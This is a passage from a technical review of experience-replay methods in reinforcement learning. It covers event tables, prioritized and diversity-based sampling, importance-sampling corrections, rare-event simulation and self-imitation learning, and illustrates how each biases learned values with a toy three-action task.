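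Kompella and colleagues added a table to the replay buffer for excursions, in which the car leaves the track. The table stored seven-second sequences of driving, each added once the car had been back on the track for two seconds. It took up 1% of a buffer of 10 million steps, enough for about 1,400 excursions, and supplied 1% of each batch. After the first 1,000 epochs (training periods), 88.9% of the policies drove without penalties, compared with 74.7% under uniform replay. In the worst run with the table, 18% of policies left the track, compared with 21% in the best run without it. Average best lap times differed by less than 0.2 seconds. In a second set of five runs, which used shorter sequences, 86.9% of the policies drove without penalties.

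This is good evidence that a small reserved share can prevent a recurring failure in a complex task. However, the table both keeps excursions for longer and guarantees them a place in the batches, and the evidence does not separate these two effects.

A smaller experiment also compared event tables with prioritized replay. An agent learned to cross a grid obstacle course with spikes near the start. In training, it always started from the same corner, but the experimenters regularly tested it from a square closer to the spikes. Across 30 runs, agents with uniform or prioritized replay learned early on to finish from the test square, then lost the ability. Agents with event tables, including a table for spikes, kept improving. Kompella and colleagues suspect that the other agents stopped training on the area around the spikes once they had learned to avoid it.

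Tables for successes speed up learning too. In a *Gran Turismo* overtaking task, the agent had to use the reduced air resistance behind another car to pass it. One table held the steps leading up to moments when the agent did this, and another held the steps leading up to a win. Each supplied 10% of the batch. All five runs with these tables were winning consistently by epoch 110, while runs with uniform replay took between 70 and 505 epochs to start winning.

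The preceding steps seem to matter, as Isele and Cosgun suggested. On the obstacle course with the spikes, a table that held only the final rewarding step did worse than a set of tables for events along the way, each with 50 steps of history. It still did worse when given a longer history, so the events along the way helped as well. Poorly chosen events usually did no worse than uniform replay unless they took up too much of the batch. Kompella and colleagues recommend limiting all event tables together to about 30% of the batch. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) applies event tables to agents that can play a game in several styles, and stores experience when certain events occur, such as damage that a particular style causes.

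Highlight replay needs less knowledge of the task. *HiER* (Horváth, Bujalance Martín and colleagues, 2024) stores every episode in an ordinary buffer and copies it to a second buffer if its total reward exceeds a threshold. It copies the whole episode, which keeps the steps that led to the success. In the paper's robot tasks, each step gives a reward of −1 unless the robot has achieved its goal. In an episode of 50 steps, for example, a threshold of −30 would admit only episodes that spent more than 20 steps at the goal. The threshold can stay fixed or rise during training, and a ratio ξ sets how much of each batch comes from the second buffer. The paper reported significant improvements over existing methods on eight simulated robot tasks.

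*Rewarded Region Replay* (2024) applies a similar idea to PPO, which normally discards its experience after a few updates. It stores trajectories whose reward exceeds a threshold and uses importance weights to correct for changes in the policy since they were collected. It drops weights above a cut-off because very large weights make training unstable. The method beat ordinary PPO in grid worlds with sparse rewards, such as one where the agent must find a key and open a door.

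Both methods, like self-imitation, draw on successes, so they do nothing to retain catastrophic states and can make a risky action such as Gamble look better than it is. Some safety methods instead reserve a buffer for dangerous states.

### Buffer design in 2026

The usual buffer has changed little since DQN. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that widely used implementations of almost every popular replay-based algorithm still keep the latest million transitions and sample them uniformly. Recent alternatives use signals other than prediction error, or are designed to fit a longer history into less memory.

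*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) samples transitions that look unusual compared with the rest of the buffer. Its simplest rule standardizes each state feature, picks the feature with the most extreme outliers, and scores each transition by the square of its standardized value for that feature. Part of each batch is sampled by score and the rest uniformly. Unlike prediction error, the score doesn't fall as the agent learns.

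They tested this on a grid with a main room and a rarely visited annex, connected by a corridor. The agent learned from a fixed set of 40,000 transitions, of which 5% came from the annex and corridor. The table gives averages over 20 seeds. The leverage methods used the special sampling rule to draw half of each batch.

| Sampling rule | Success from rare area | Value error, rare area | Value error, main room |
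|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.882 | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized by prediction error | 0.888 | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Leverage score | 0.941 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Uniform within the top tenth of scores | 0.978 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Half from each area, using labels | 0.987 | 1.06 | 0.72 |

The gain in the rare area came with less accurate values in the main room, though success there stayed high. The gain depended on leaving out importance weights. Saxena and Scheinker found that training with full importance-weight correction matched training with uniform sampling.

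The score identifies numerically unusual states, which may not be the ones that matter. In a second task, a simulated arm pushed an object to a goal, and 35 of 985 recorded episodes required going around an obstacle. No single number in the state marked these episodes as rare. Scoring individual transitions gave success rates between 0.38 and 0.51 on the rare task, compared with 0.49 for uniform sampling. Scoring 24-step stretches, described by the object's position relative to its goal, raised the rate to 0.69, and sampling with labels reached 0.74. In the three-action task, which has only one state, the score could not distinguish a disaster from a harmless outcome because it ignores rewards.

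*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) keeps the sampling formula of prioritized replay but uses the sum of novelty and surprise as the priority instead of the prediction error. Novelty is high when a network trained to compress and reconstruct images reconstructs the current one badly. Surprise is the error in predicting the next state's compressed form.

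The method, which combines novelty and surprise, did better than existing ones on four of five simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. On the fifth, which involved running at high speed, ordinary prioritized replay was best, although it had done poorly on a walking task. Using both signals worked better than using either alone, and novelty alone beat surprise alone on most tasks. These results concern learning speed rather than retention, because the buffer had room for a million transitions and training lasted a million steps, so nothing had to be discarded. Both signals also tend to fade as the networks that compute them learn, so a familiar catastrophe could lose priority here too.

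*Endpoint Replay* changes what the buffer keeps to address a flaw in any memory made of isolated transitions, including those that Isele and Cosgun's rules select. If the memory holds the step from s₀ to s₁ but no step that starts at s₁, training never directly corrects the value estimate for s₁. That estimate drifts with the network's other updates, and so does the Q-learning target for s₀, which depends on it.

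Panahi and colleagues avoid this by joining steps. When transitions leave a small buffer of recent experience, the algorithm merges ten consecutive steps into one jump, which records the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action at the end. The next jump starts where this one stopped, so within an episode training also updates the value of each endpoint. In a controlled test, learners trained on such jumps found the correct values for the endpoints, while learners trained on the same number of isolated steps diverged.

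On 12 Atari games with ten seeds each, a buffer of 10,000 recent transitions and 90,000 jumps did better than a standard buffer of a million transitions on six games, tied on one and did slightly worse on five. With only 10,000 jumps, it fell somewhat short of the standard buffer overall. A random sample of past transitions, as in distribution matching, did poorly at both sizes.

Each batch of 32 contained 28 recent transitions and 4 jumps. If the agent trains every four steps, as DQN does, it draws a transition about 7 times while it is recent and the jump that contains it about 10 times afterwards. The 90,000 jumps cover up to 900,000 steps, so this buffer goes back about as far as the standard one and then loses a disaster in the same way. It also discards the states inside each jump, so unless a crash comes on a jump's first step, the buffer keeps an earlier decision and drops the one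 immediately before the crash.

Old jumps come from worse policies and would make states look less valuable than they now are. To compensate, the algorithm gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than to those below it. This suits environments with little randomness, but Panahi and colleagues say it would not be appropriate in highly random ones. In the three-action task, for example, if outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, an agent trained only with this rule would value Gamble at 5 and Hazard at about 2.8, and would prefer both to Safe.

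## How selective replay changes learned values

Giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones, as Endpoint Replay does, can change which action an agent prefers however much data it collects. Replaying one situation more often than another is a different kind of bias and often does less harm. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate the two by splitting the probability of replaying a stored transition into two factors:

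P(transition) = P(its state-action pair) × P(this outcome, given the pair)

### Replaying some pairs more often

Suppose an agent with a table of values replays Hazard ten times as often as Safe but draws Hazard's outcomes at their true frequencies. Hazard's estimate approaches 0.97 sooner, and Safe's still approaches 2. As long as the agent keeps updating every pair, the emphasis changes how fast it learns but not the final values.

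This does not hold for a neural network, because its estimates for different states share weights. Suppose a network can give only one estimate for two states whose true values are 10 and 0. If it trains on squared error, it settles on their average, weighted by how often it trains on each state. That is 5 with equal replay, and 9 if the agent replays the higher-value state nine times as often. Extra replay makes the network more accurate for some states and less accurate for others, as in Saxena and Scheinker's grid.

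Replaying some states more often can also change the policy. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports that, in experiments on a four-state task, the number of optimal actions Q-learning identified depended directly on the distribution of the training data because of an unwanted correlation between the features describing the states.

### Replaying some outcomes more often

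An estimate for a pair is an average of that pair's outcomes, so replaying some of them more often changes it even in a table. Prioritized replay does this whenever its importance weights correct only part of the uneven sampling. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out the effect. The agent draws an outcome with error δ in proportion to |δ|^α, the weight shrinks the update in proportion to |δ|^(−αβ), and squared-error training contributes a factor of |δ|. The outcome therefore pulls on the estimate with a strength proportional to

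|δ|^(1 + α(1 − β))

If β is 1, the exponent is 1 and the estimate settles at the mean. If β is smaller, outcomes far from the estimate influence it too much. The table shows where the estimates settle in the three-action task with α = 0.6, assuming that the agent keeps its priorities up to date and does not cap its errors.

| Correction | Safe | Gamble | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
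| Partial (β = 0.4) | 2 | 1.66 | −3.7 |
| None (β = 0) | 2 | 2.02 | −7.9 |

The bias gives too much weight to both rare wins and rare disasters. It makes Hazard look worse than it is, which does no harm here, but without correction it also makes Gamble look slightly better than Safe.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested a similar choice, between a safe action with a reward of 2 and a risky one with a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. When they raised β from 0.4 towards 1 during training, the agent with prioritized replay averaged 1.59 over training, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay. Both had learned the safe action by the end. This roughly matches the formula, which gives the risky action a value of 3.3 when β is 0.4 and less than 2 once β passes about 0.7. With β fixed at 0.4, prioritized replay scored 0.95 lower than their corrected method, nearly the whole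 difference between the two actions' mean rewards.

Even when replay frequencies are correct, the loss function can bias the estimated mean. With uniform replay and errors capped at 1, Hazard's estimate Q settles at 2.99, where 0.99 × (3 − Q) = 0.01 × 1. The cap makes a disaster count as only slightly worse than an ordinary outcome, so the agent chooses Hazard.

### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

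Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, use outcome bias deliberately to make an agent more cautious. At each iteration, their Q-learning algorithm updates a table either from memory, with probability v, or from a new real transition. The agent in effect learns the values of an altered environment, in which each outcome of a pair has the probability

(1 − m) × true probability + m × replayed probability

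where m is the share of the pair's updates that come from replay.

They proved that the learned values converge with probability 1 if the replay probabilities converge, the agent keeps trying every action in the states it keeps visiting, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof treats the replay rule at each moment as defining an altered environment with its own correct values. As the rule converges, those correct values converge too, and the estimates approach them. The theorem does not by itself cover prioritized replay, because its replay probabilities depend on the estimates whose convergence is in question.

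Their safety rule has two steps:

1. It picks a state-action pair in proportion to the variance of the immediate rewards the agent has received there.
2. Among the distinct rewards seen for that pair, it picks reward r in proportion to e^(−kr), so that lower rewards come up more often. It then picks among the next states seen with that reward.

The experiments used k = 5, which is large enough that replay almost always selects the worst recorded reward. The second step considers distinct rewards, so a penalty received once counts as much in that step as one received a thousand times.

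They tested the rule in two small grids, with v = 0.5 and 50,000 training episodes that each started at a random position. In a 4 × 5 grid, the reward was 150 for reaching the goal and −1 for an ordinary move. Certain moves on the direct route gave 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 20. Ordinary Q-learning took the direct route, while the agent with biased replay took a longer route around these volatile moves. That agent gave up an expected reward of 20 for each volatile move it avoided and lost 1 for each extra step.

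The second grid had 4 × 6 squares and a cliff along one edge. The agent received a reward of −12 for falling, +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Each action, except moves into the goal, had a 0.1 probability of sending the agent in a random direction instead. The agent trained with ordinary Q-learning walked along the cliff edge, which is the best route on average, while the agent with biased replay kept further away.

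Szlak and Shamir also ran two earlier methods for cautious learning. One gave negative errors more weight than positive ones. It found the safe route in the first grid, but on the cliff, at every setting they tried, it either jumped off at once or walked along the edge. The other method planned for the worst possible sequence of states. It was safe on the cliff but not in the first grid, where the moves were certain and the risk came from the rewards.

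These experiments show that biased replay can produce a cautious route for two kinds of risk. Szlak and Shamir describe the loss of expected return as slight, but they show the learned routes without measuring returns or falls. Both environments are small enough to store the learned values in a table, so the results don't show whether the method works with a neural network.

The bias can be larger than the formula for m gives. The formula assumes that every real step visits the pair, but an agent that avoids a pair rarely updates it from real steps, so nearly all of the pair's updates come from replay. In the three-action task, the variance rule would give Hazard 98% of all replay. With v = 0.5, the formula then gives Hazard a value of about −98. If the agent tries Hazard on only 1% of its real steps, the value is about −198, almost what it would be if every try ended in disaster.

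### When extra caution costs reward

A much milder bias can change decisions too. If disasters make up 10% of Hazard's updates instead of 1%, its value becomes

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−200) = −17.3

instead of 0.97. This doesn't change the best action, because Safe was already better. An experimenter who saw only this task might conclude that replaying disasters ten times too often is harmless.

Now suppose Hazard usually gives a reward of 5, with the same chance of a disaster. Its mean reward is then 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 200 = 2.95, which makes it the best action. With disasters at 10% of the updates, the agent values Hazard at −15.5 and chooses Safe, which earns 0.95 less per episode on average. It would still choose Safe if disasters made up only 1.5% of the updates.

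This is a mistake if the reward of −200 already measures how bad the disaster is, because biased replay then exaggerates the harm. In the original task, replaying disasters at 10% has the same effect on Hazard's value as changing the penalty from −200 to −2,027. A designer who wants more caution can raise the penalty directly, which makes the choice visible in the reward function and keeps the effective penalty from changing with the contents of the buffer.

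The variance rule can also discourage harmless actions. For example, an action that pays 0 or 5 with equal probability has a worst outcome of zero and a mean of 2.5, which is higher than Safe's 2. But if replay supplies more than 20% of the action's updates and always selects the zero, the action's learned value falls below 2.

### Sampling extremes without biasing the mean

Statisticians have a method for drawing rare outcomes more often without changing the estimated mean, called importance sampling. Suppose outcome x has a true probability p(x) and a value f(x). The agent draws outcomes with some other probability q(x) and multiplies each value by the weight p(x)/q(x). The average result is

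Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = μ

which is the true mean. The choice of q affects only how much single draws vary around it:

variance = Σ p(x)² f(x)² / q(x) − μ²

Because the probabilities q(x) must add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the sum is at least (Σ p(x)|f(x)|)². The sum reaches this minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x)|f(x)|, which is an outcome's probability times its absolute size. Owen (2018) gives this as the optimal sampling rule in his lecture *Monte Carlo*.

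For Hazard, p|f| is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 for the ordinary outcome and 0.01 × 200 = 2 for the disaster, which add up to 4.97.

| Outcome | True probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.657 | 4.97 |
| −200 | 0.01 | 0.402 | 0.025 | −4.97 |

The agent draws disasters about 40% of the time, and the weighted outcomes still average 0.97. The variance of one draw falls from about 408 to 4.97² − 0.97², or about 24. An agent would need about 1,540 draws at the natural frequencies, but 90 with this scheme, to make the standard error half the difference between Hazard and Safe.

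Because the rule uses the absolute value, it supports keeping both great successes and disasters in memory, but it works only if the agent also records how often each occurs. In Gamble, all of the value comes from wins, so the best scheme draws only wins and multiplies each by 0.1, the probability of winning. Every draw then gives 10 × 0.1 = 1, the correct answer, with no variance. Without the 0.1, the estimate would be 10.

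A simple way to keep this record is to use a counter that doesn't change when outcomes are evicted from the buffer. Suppose an agent has tried Hazard 5,000 times and had 50 disasters, and its buffer holds all 50 disasters and 50 ordinary outcomes. The plain average of the buffer is −98.5. The counter shows that disasters made up 1% of the tries, so each stored disaster gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary outcome gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is 0.97.

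The weights can only be as accurate as the record. With one disaster in 100 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the disaster's probability is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which corresponds to a value for Hazard between about 2.9 and −8. Narrowing this range requires new experience.

Badly chosen sampling probabilities can make an estimate worse. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. Stretching the simulated duration of every task fourfold made long projects common, but the weights became so unequal that 10,000 simulations carried about as much information as 5. One simulation had 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determined the planned finishing date cut the variance about 1,200-fold compared with ordinary sampling.

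Drawing a fixed share, a, of the samples at their natural frequencies keeps every importance-sampling weight from exceeding 1/a. Kompella and colleagues advise leaving about 70% of each batch to ordinary experience, which would cap these weights at about 1.43.

### Correcting prioritized replay

A learning agent adjusts an existing estimate Q, so it needs to average the error, f(x) − Q. The same derivation gives an optimal sampling probability proportional to p(x)|f(x) − Q|. If Hazard's estimate is correct, the agent should draw disasters exactly half the time, which reduces the variance further, to about 16.

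Prioritized replay samples outcomes in this way if α is 1 and its priorities are current. With full weights, each draw then moves the estimate by the same amount, up for an ordinary outcome and down for a disaster. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that these equal steps have the lowest variance of any combination of sampling scheme and loss function with the same expected update. They also showed that, with this sampling, the agent can drop the weights if it trains on the absolute error instead of the squared error. With uniform replay, training on the absolute error would move the estimate toward the median outcome, which is 3 for Hazard.

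Full correction keeps some benefit from drawing extremes more often but removes the extra emphasis on neglected parts of the environment. Saxena and Scheinker's gains in the rare annex depended on that emphasis.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof therefore correct only the outcomes. Their simplest method, SAMPLE, draws a transition by priority, finds all the stored transitions with the same state and action, and trains on one of those chosen at random. A disaster with a large error still makes the agent replay Hazard more often, but if disasters are 1% of the stored Hazard outcomes, they are also only 1% of the Hazard outcomes the agent trains on. At a cliff where every step forward ends in a fall, all the matching transitions are falls, so SAMPLE does not reduce the emphasis on them.

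One comparison used ten seeds on an icy 8 × 8 grid, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole. Late in training, agents with ordinary prioritized replay reached the goal 62% of the time, compared with 87% for SAMPLE and 86% for uniform replay. Results varied a good deal between seeds. In a separate test with β fixed at 0.4, the confidence interval for SAMPLE's advantage over prioritized replay on this grid included zero.

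Few screens in a video game repeat exactly, so they grouped screens with a separate network that compresses each one into a short code. They used five games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and disturbed the rewards during training. Each positive reward lost 30 points with probability 0.02 and otherwise gained about 0.6, which left its mean unchanged. They tested the agents on the undisturbed games. The table gives scores averaged over all of training, with five seeds.

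| Game | Uniform | Prioritized | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Rare, extreme rewards badly hurt prioritized replay in four of the games, and SAMPLE recovered most or all of the loss. But uniform replay, which has neither bias, did about as well as SAMPLE in four games and better in *Freeway*. The experiment supports correcting prioritized replay when it is used, but gives little reason to prefer the corrected version to uniform replay on these games. Learning rates may also have affected the results, because the researchers chose them on the undisturbed games.

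Ordinary tuning can have much of the same effect. Setting β to 1 throughout almost eliminated the difference between prioritized replay and SAMPLE in the two simplest environments.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can produce new disasters more often than they occur in reality, and importance weights can correct for the difference. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies events that occur with a known probability ε whatever the agent does, such as a broken link in a computer network. The simulator produces the event with a higher probability ε̂. The algorithm multiplies the learning target by ε/ε̂ when the event occurs and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not.

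The algorithm also learns a good value for ε̂. It maintains running estimates of T, the rare event's contribution to a state's value, and U, the contribution of everything else. It sets ε̂ to |T| / (|T| + |U|), within limits that keep both kinds of outcome possible. If the same rule applied to Hazard's disasters, T would be −2 and U would be 2.97, so ε̂ would be 0.40, as in the derivation above.

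They first tested their method on random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001. For every step their method took, they gave the standard algorithm 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event at least once. Their method still produced more accurate values over 70 runs.

A larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The network had no spare routes, so a single broken link could leave traffic undelivered and bring a heavy penalty. The algorithm raised the daily probability of a failure from 0.00896 to 0.155. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the standard algorithm's estimate varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

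Frank and colleagues evaluated only a fixed policy in these tests, so the results show better estimates rather than better decisions. The method also requires the true probability of the event and assumes that the agent's actions do not affect it. Hazard breaks this assumption because its disaster happens only if the agent chooses it. *FIRE* (2022) extends the weights to Q-learning, so that an agent managing edge-computing services can learn which actions to take when failures are rare. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the rare events are known in advance. Its method discovers them while estimating their probability, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods it was compared with.

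*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) learns the policy and the sampling probabilities together. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator's settings, such as the wind around a helicopter, to reduce the variance of the policy updates. The designer has to specify which settings the algorithm may change but does not have to identify which events are dangerous. The policy updates use importance weights so that the algorithm still learns a policy for the true environment. A poor choice of sampling probabilities therefore slows learning but does not change which policy the algorithm aims for.

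Ciosek and Whiteson tested their algorithm on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. They ran each method 48 times. When the agent could tell the two kinds of episode apart, their algorithm learned to make about 80% of training episodes rare ones. It learned ordinary episodes more slowly but did much better on average over the true mix. The comparison algorithm, which trained on episodes at their natural frequencies, improved only on ordinary episodes, which hardly affected its average penalty.

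When the agent could not tell rare episodes from ordinary ones, the learned share of rare episodes was about 90%. The algorithm also caught up quickly on ordinary episodes, because what it learned in the rare ones carried over. These shares are close to what the p|f| rule gives. If the penalty in a rare episode is 1,000 times as large as in an ordinary one, the rule would make 91% of the draws rare.

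In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and a wall was occasionally close enough for the arm to hit. The new algorithm learned a policy that avoided the wall, while the comparison algorithm did not solve the task.

### Extreme events in human decisions

People also tend to give extreme events more weight than their frequency justifies. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) argues that this can be a reasonable use of limited time. It models a person who can imagine only a few possible outcomes before deciding. It makes sense for this person to use importance sampling with the p|f| rule, which means imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability times how extreme they are, and then giving the extreme ones less weight in the final judgement.

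Their example is Russian roulette with six chambers, where surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1 billion. A person who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need 51 samples to decline the game at least 99.99% of the time. Under the p|f| rule, one sample is enough because it will almost certainly be death.

The weights in this model do not fully remove the bias when there are few samples. They have to add up to 1, so if only one sample is drawn, it gets all the weight, however improbable it was. Lieder and colleagues argue that the bias is worth accepting because the estimates vary much less. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, and a replay algorithm that draws millions of transitions has much less need to accept it. An agent that replays extremes without weights stays biased however many samples it draws.

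The model predicts that the more extreme an event is, the more people overestimate its frequency. In a test of this prediction, 78 participants (after exclusions) estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. Overestimation and rated extremity were moderately correlated across events (rank correlation 0.46). Participants overestimated the number of murders by a factor of about 159 and underestimated by about half the number of people who had moved home.

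This fits the model, but the study measured a correlation, so other explanations remain possible. News coverage is an obvious one, since the media cover murders far more than house moves, and earlier research found that people overestimate causes of death more when those causes get more coverage.

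## Learning from the agent's best past episodes

Self-imitation changes the policy directly, whereas replaying a success in Q-learning raises a value estimate, which may then change the agent's choice of action. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) proposed the version that most later work builds on.

They added it to A2C, which is closely related to the A3C algorithm used in the Pong experiment. A2C learns the probability of each action, π(a|s), and a value estimate, V(s). It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than V(s) and less likely if it was worse. Like A3C, it has no replay buffer, so a rare success influences only one update.

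### The self-imitation algorithm

The combined algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays for a few steps, and A2C makes its ordinary update from them.
2. When an episode ends, the algorithm computes the return R from each of its steps and stores the state, action and R in a buffer. On Atari, the buffer held 100,000 steps.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps, favouring those with a large (R − V(s))₊. This is the amount by which the old return exceeds the current value estimate, or zero if it does not.
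4. It adjusts the network to reduce two losses, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times (four on Atari) before the agent plays again.

policy loss = −log π(a|s) × (R − V(s))₊

value loss = ½ [(R − V(s))₊]²

The first loss makes the stored action more likely, and the second raises V towards R. Suppose a step had a return of 15 and V is now 10. The step gets a weight of 5, which shrinks as V rises and reaches zero when V is 15. If the agent later forgets the success and V falls, the weight becomes positive again. The agent can then train on the step again if the buffer still holds it and its recorded priority is up to date.

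Returns below V, such as those from crashes, have no effect on either loss.

### Why a past return can justify imitation

Let Q*(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same state always have the same result. If the agent once received a return of R after taking a, it could repeat everything it did and receive R again. The best policy must do at least as well, so

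Q*(s, a) ≥ R

An estimate below R is therefore too low and should rise, but one above R may be correct, because the agent may have played badly after taking a. This leads to the loss ½ [(R − Q(s, a))₊]², which only raises the estimate.

Oh and colleagues derived their two losses from this loss. They used a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices varied. There, Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s). Substituting this into the loss splits the update into one part that changes the policy and another that changes V. As α approaches zero, these parts take the form of the policy loss and the value loss. The derivation holds whichever policy produced the data, so the method does not use importance weights to correct for changes in the policy.

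### Results in grid worlds and Atari games

The first test was a small grid where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. For a long time, A2C opened the door but got no further. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to repeat its first chance success with the door, which gave it more opportunities to find the treasure.

A second version put two apples worth 1 point each near the start and limited episodes to 50 steps. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. The only agent that consistently learned the best route combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Without the bonus, the best episodes an agent has to imitate may be ones in which it collected only apples.

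Oh and colleagues then trained agents on 49 Atari games for 50 million steps each.

| Agent | Median score (human = 100%) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 96.1% | 23 |
| A2C with self-imitation | 138.7% | 29 |
| A2C with the same sampling but a different loss | 46.8% | 18 |

Self-imitation improved A2C on 35 of the 49 games, including 11 of 14 known to be hard to explore. The agent in the last row used the loss of an earlier method, ACER, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the current one chooses it 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.02, so a success the agent has almost stopped repeating has little influence on learning. Oh and colleagues suspect this is why the agent did badly, though they did not test the ratio separately.

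The clearest example of an agent failing to retain a success comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where plain A2C often picked up the first key by chance but never learned to do so consistently. With self-imitation, the agent learned this soon after its first success and went on to open a door. It scored 2,500 points in an experiment on hard games, while three agents with exploration bonuses scored between 75 and 273. In the 49-game experiment, it scored 1,100. The two experiments used different strengths of importance weighting for the prioritized sampling (β = 0.1 and 0.4), which may explain some of the difference.

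In *Venture*, the agent never received a positive reward in training, so it had no success to imitate and scored 0. One of the agents with exploration bonuses scored 1,400.

Imitating early successes can also keep an agent from improving later. Self-imitation lowered the score from 57,372 to 31,309 in *Star Gunner* and from 399 to 311 in *James Bond*. In both games, the agent learned faster at first and then stopped improving. Making fewer self-imitation updates, or giving them less weight later in training, solved the problem. The published scores do not include this fix because they use one setting for all games.

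### When the high return was luck

The lower-bound argument holds when an agent finds a good sequence of actions by luck, because the agent can repeat it. The argument can fail when the environment is random, because the same actions may not have the same result next time. Q* is then still at least as high as the *average* return of any policy, but a single return can be far above Q*. For example, Gamble returns 10 in one try out of ten, but its true value is 1.

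Suppose an agent in the three-action task has learned to choose Safe, so V is 2. The table compares how self-imitation and an ordinary update change each action's probability on average, assuming the agent replays outcomes at their true frequencies.

| Action | Self-imitation weights | Average per try | Ordinary update, average per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 8 for a win, 0 otherwise | 0.8 | −1 |
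| Hazard | 1 for a reward of 3, 0 for a disaster | 0.99 | −1.03 |

Self-imitation makes both of the worse actions more likely and ignores every disaster. The ordinary update also counts bad outcomes, so it makes these actions less likely. If the two updates have equal weight, the net push is against both actions, but by only 0.04 for Hazard. With four self-imitation updates for each ordinary one, as on Atari, the net push becomes +2.2 for Gamble and +2.9 for Hazard, and the agent starts to abandon Safe.

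Prioritized sampling makes this worse. When V is 2, only Gamble's wins and Hazard's ordinary outcomes have a positive priority, so they dominate the batches even if the buffer contains few of them. Because Gamble's wins exceed V by a large amount, they are both more likely to be drawn and weighted more heavily once drawn.

The ordinary update has another disadvantage: it learns about Gamble only when the agent chooses it, whereas stored wins can keep promoting it at any time. Suppose the agent chooses only between Safe and Gamble, its value estimate is accurate and the two kinds of update have equal weight. If a share f of the replayed steps are Gamble wins and the rest are Safe, the two pressures balance when the agent chooses Gamble with probability

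p = 8f / (1 + 7f)

The agent keeps choosing Gamble about 7% of the time if wins make up 1% of the replayed steps, and 47% of the time if they make up 10%. So the ordinary update can stop the agent from gambling all the time, but it can't remove the bias.

The value loss could limit how much the agent learns from a win, since a higher V reduces the win's weight. But V would then overstate what the agent can expect, and the loss had a coefficient of only 0.01 on Atari. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) describes a trade-off in which the method converges faster, but to values that are too high. In its experiments, this optimistic bias improved performance more consistently than the bias from uncorrected multi-step updates, another common shortcut. Some optimism can therefore help in practice, though it is harmful in a task like Gamble.

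A more direct remedy is to imitate an action only if its average return over several tries is above V. Gamble passes this test 10% of the time after one try, 7% after 10 tries, and about 1% after 50. Averaging over several tries requires the agent to recognise when it has been in the same situation before, or to go back and try again.

### Which successes to keep

Oh and colleagues store whole episodes, good and bad, and train the agent to imitate only the steps whose return exceeds the value estimate V. Other methods select which experience to keep when storing it.

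*Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) keeps only the episodes with the highest returns. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's current behaviour from the stored episodes. The agent gets extra reward when the discriminator classifies its current behaviour as coming from the stored episodes, so it receives a reward at every step even if the environment gives one only occasionally.

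They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with ten runs per task. It improved PPO on most of the tasks. When they delayed the rewards, delivering them only every 20 steps, it improved PPO by a large margin on every task. The results also depended on the size of the buffer. On one walking task, a buffer of 500 steps gave the discriminator too few examples, while a buffer of 5,000 steps included too many mediocre episodes.

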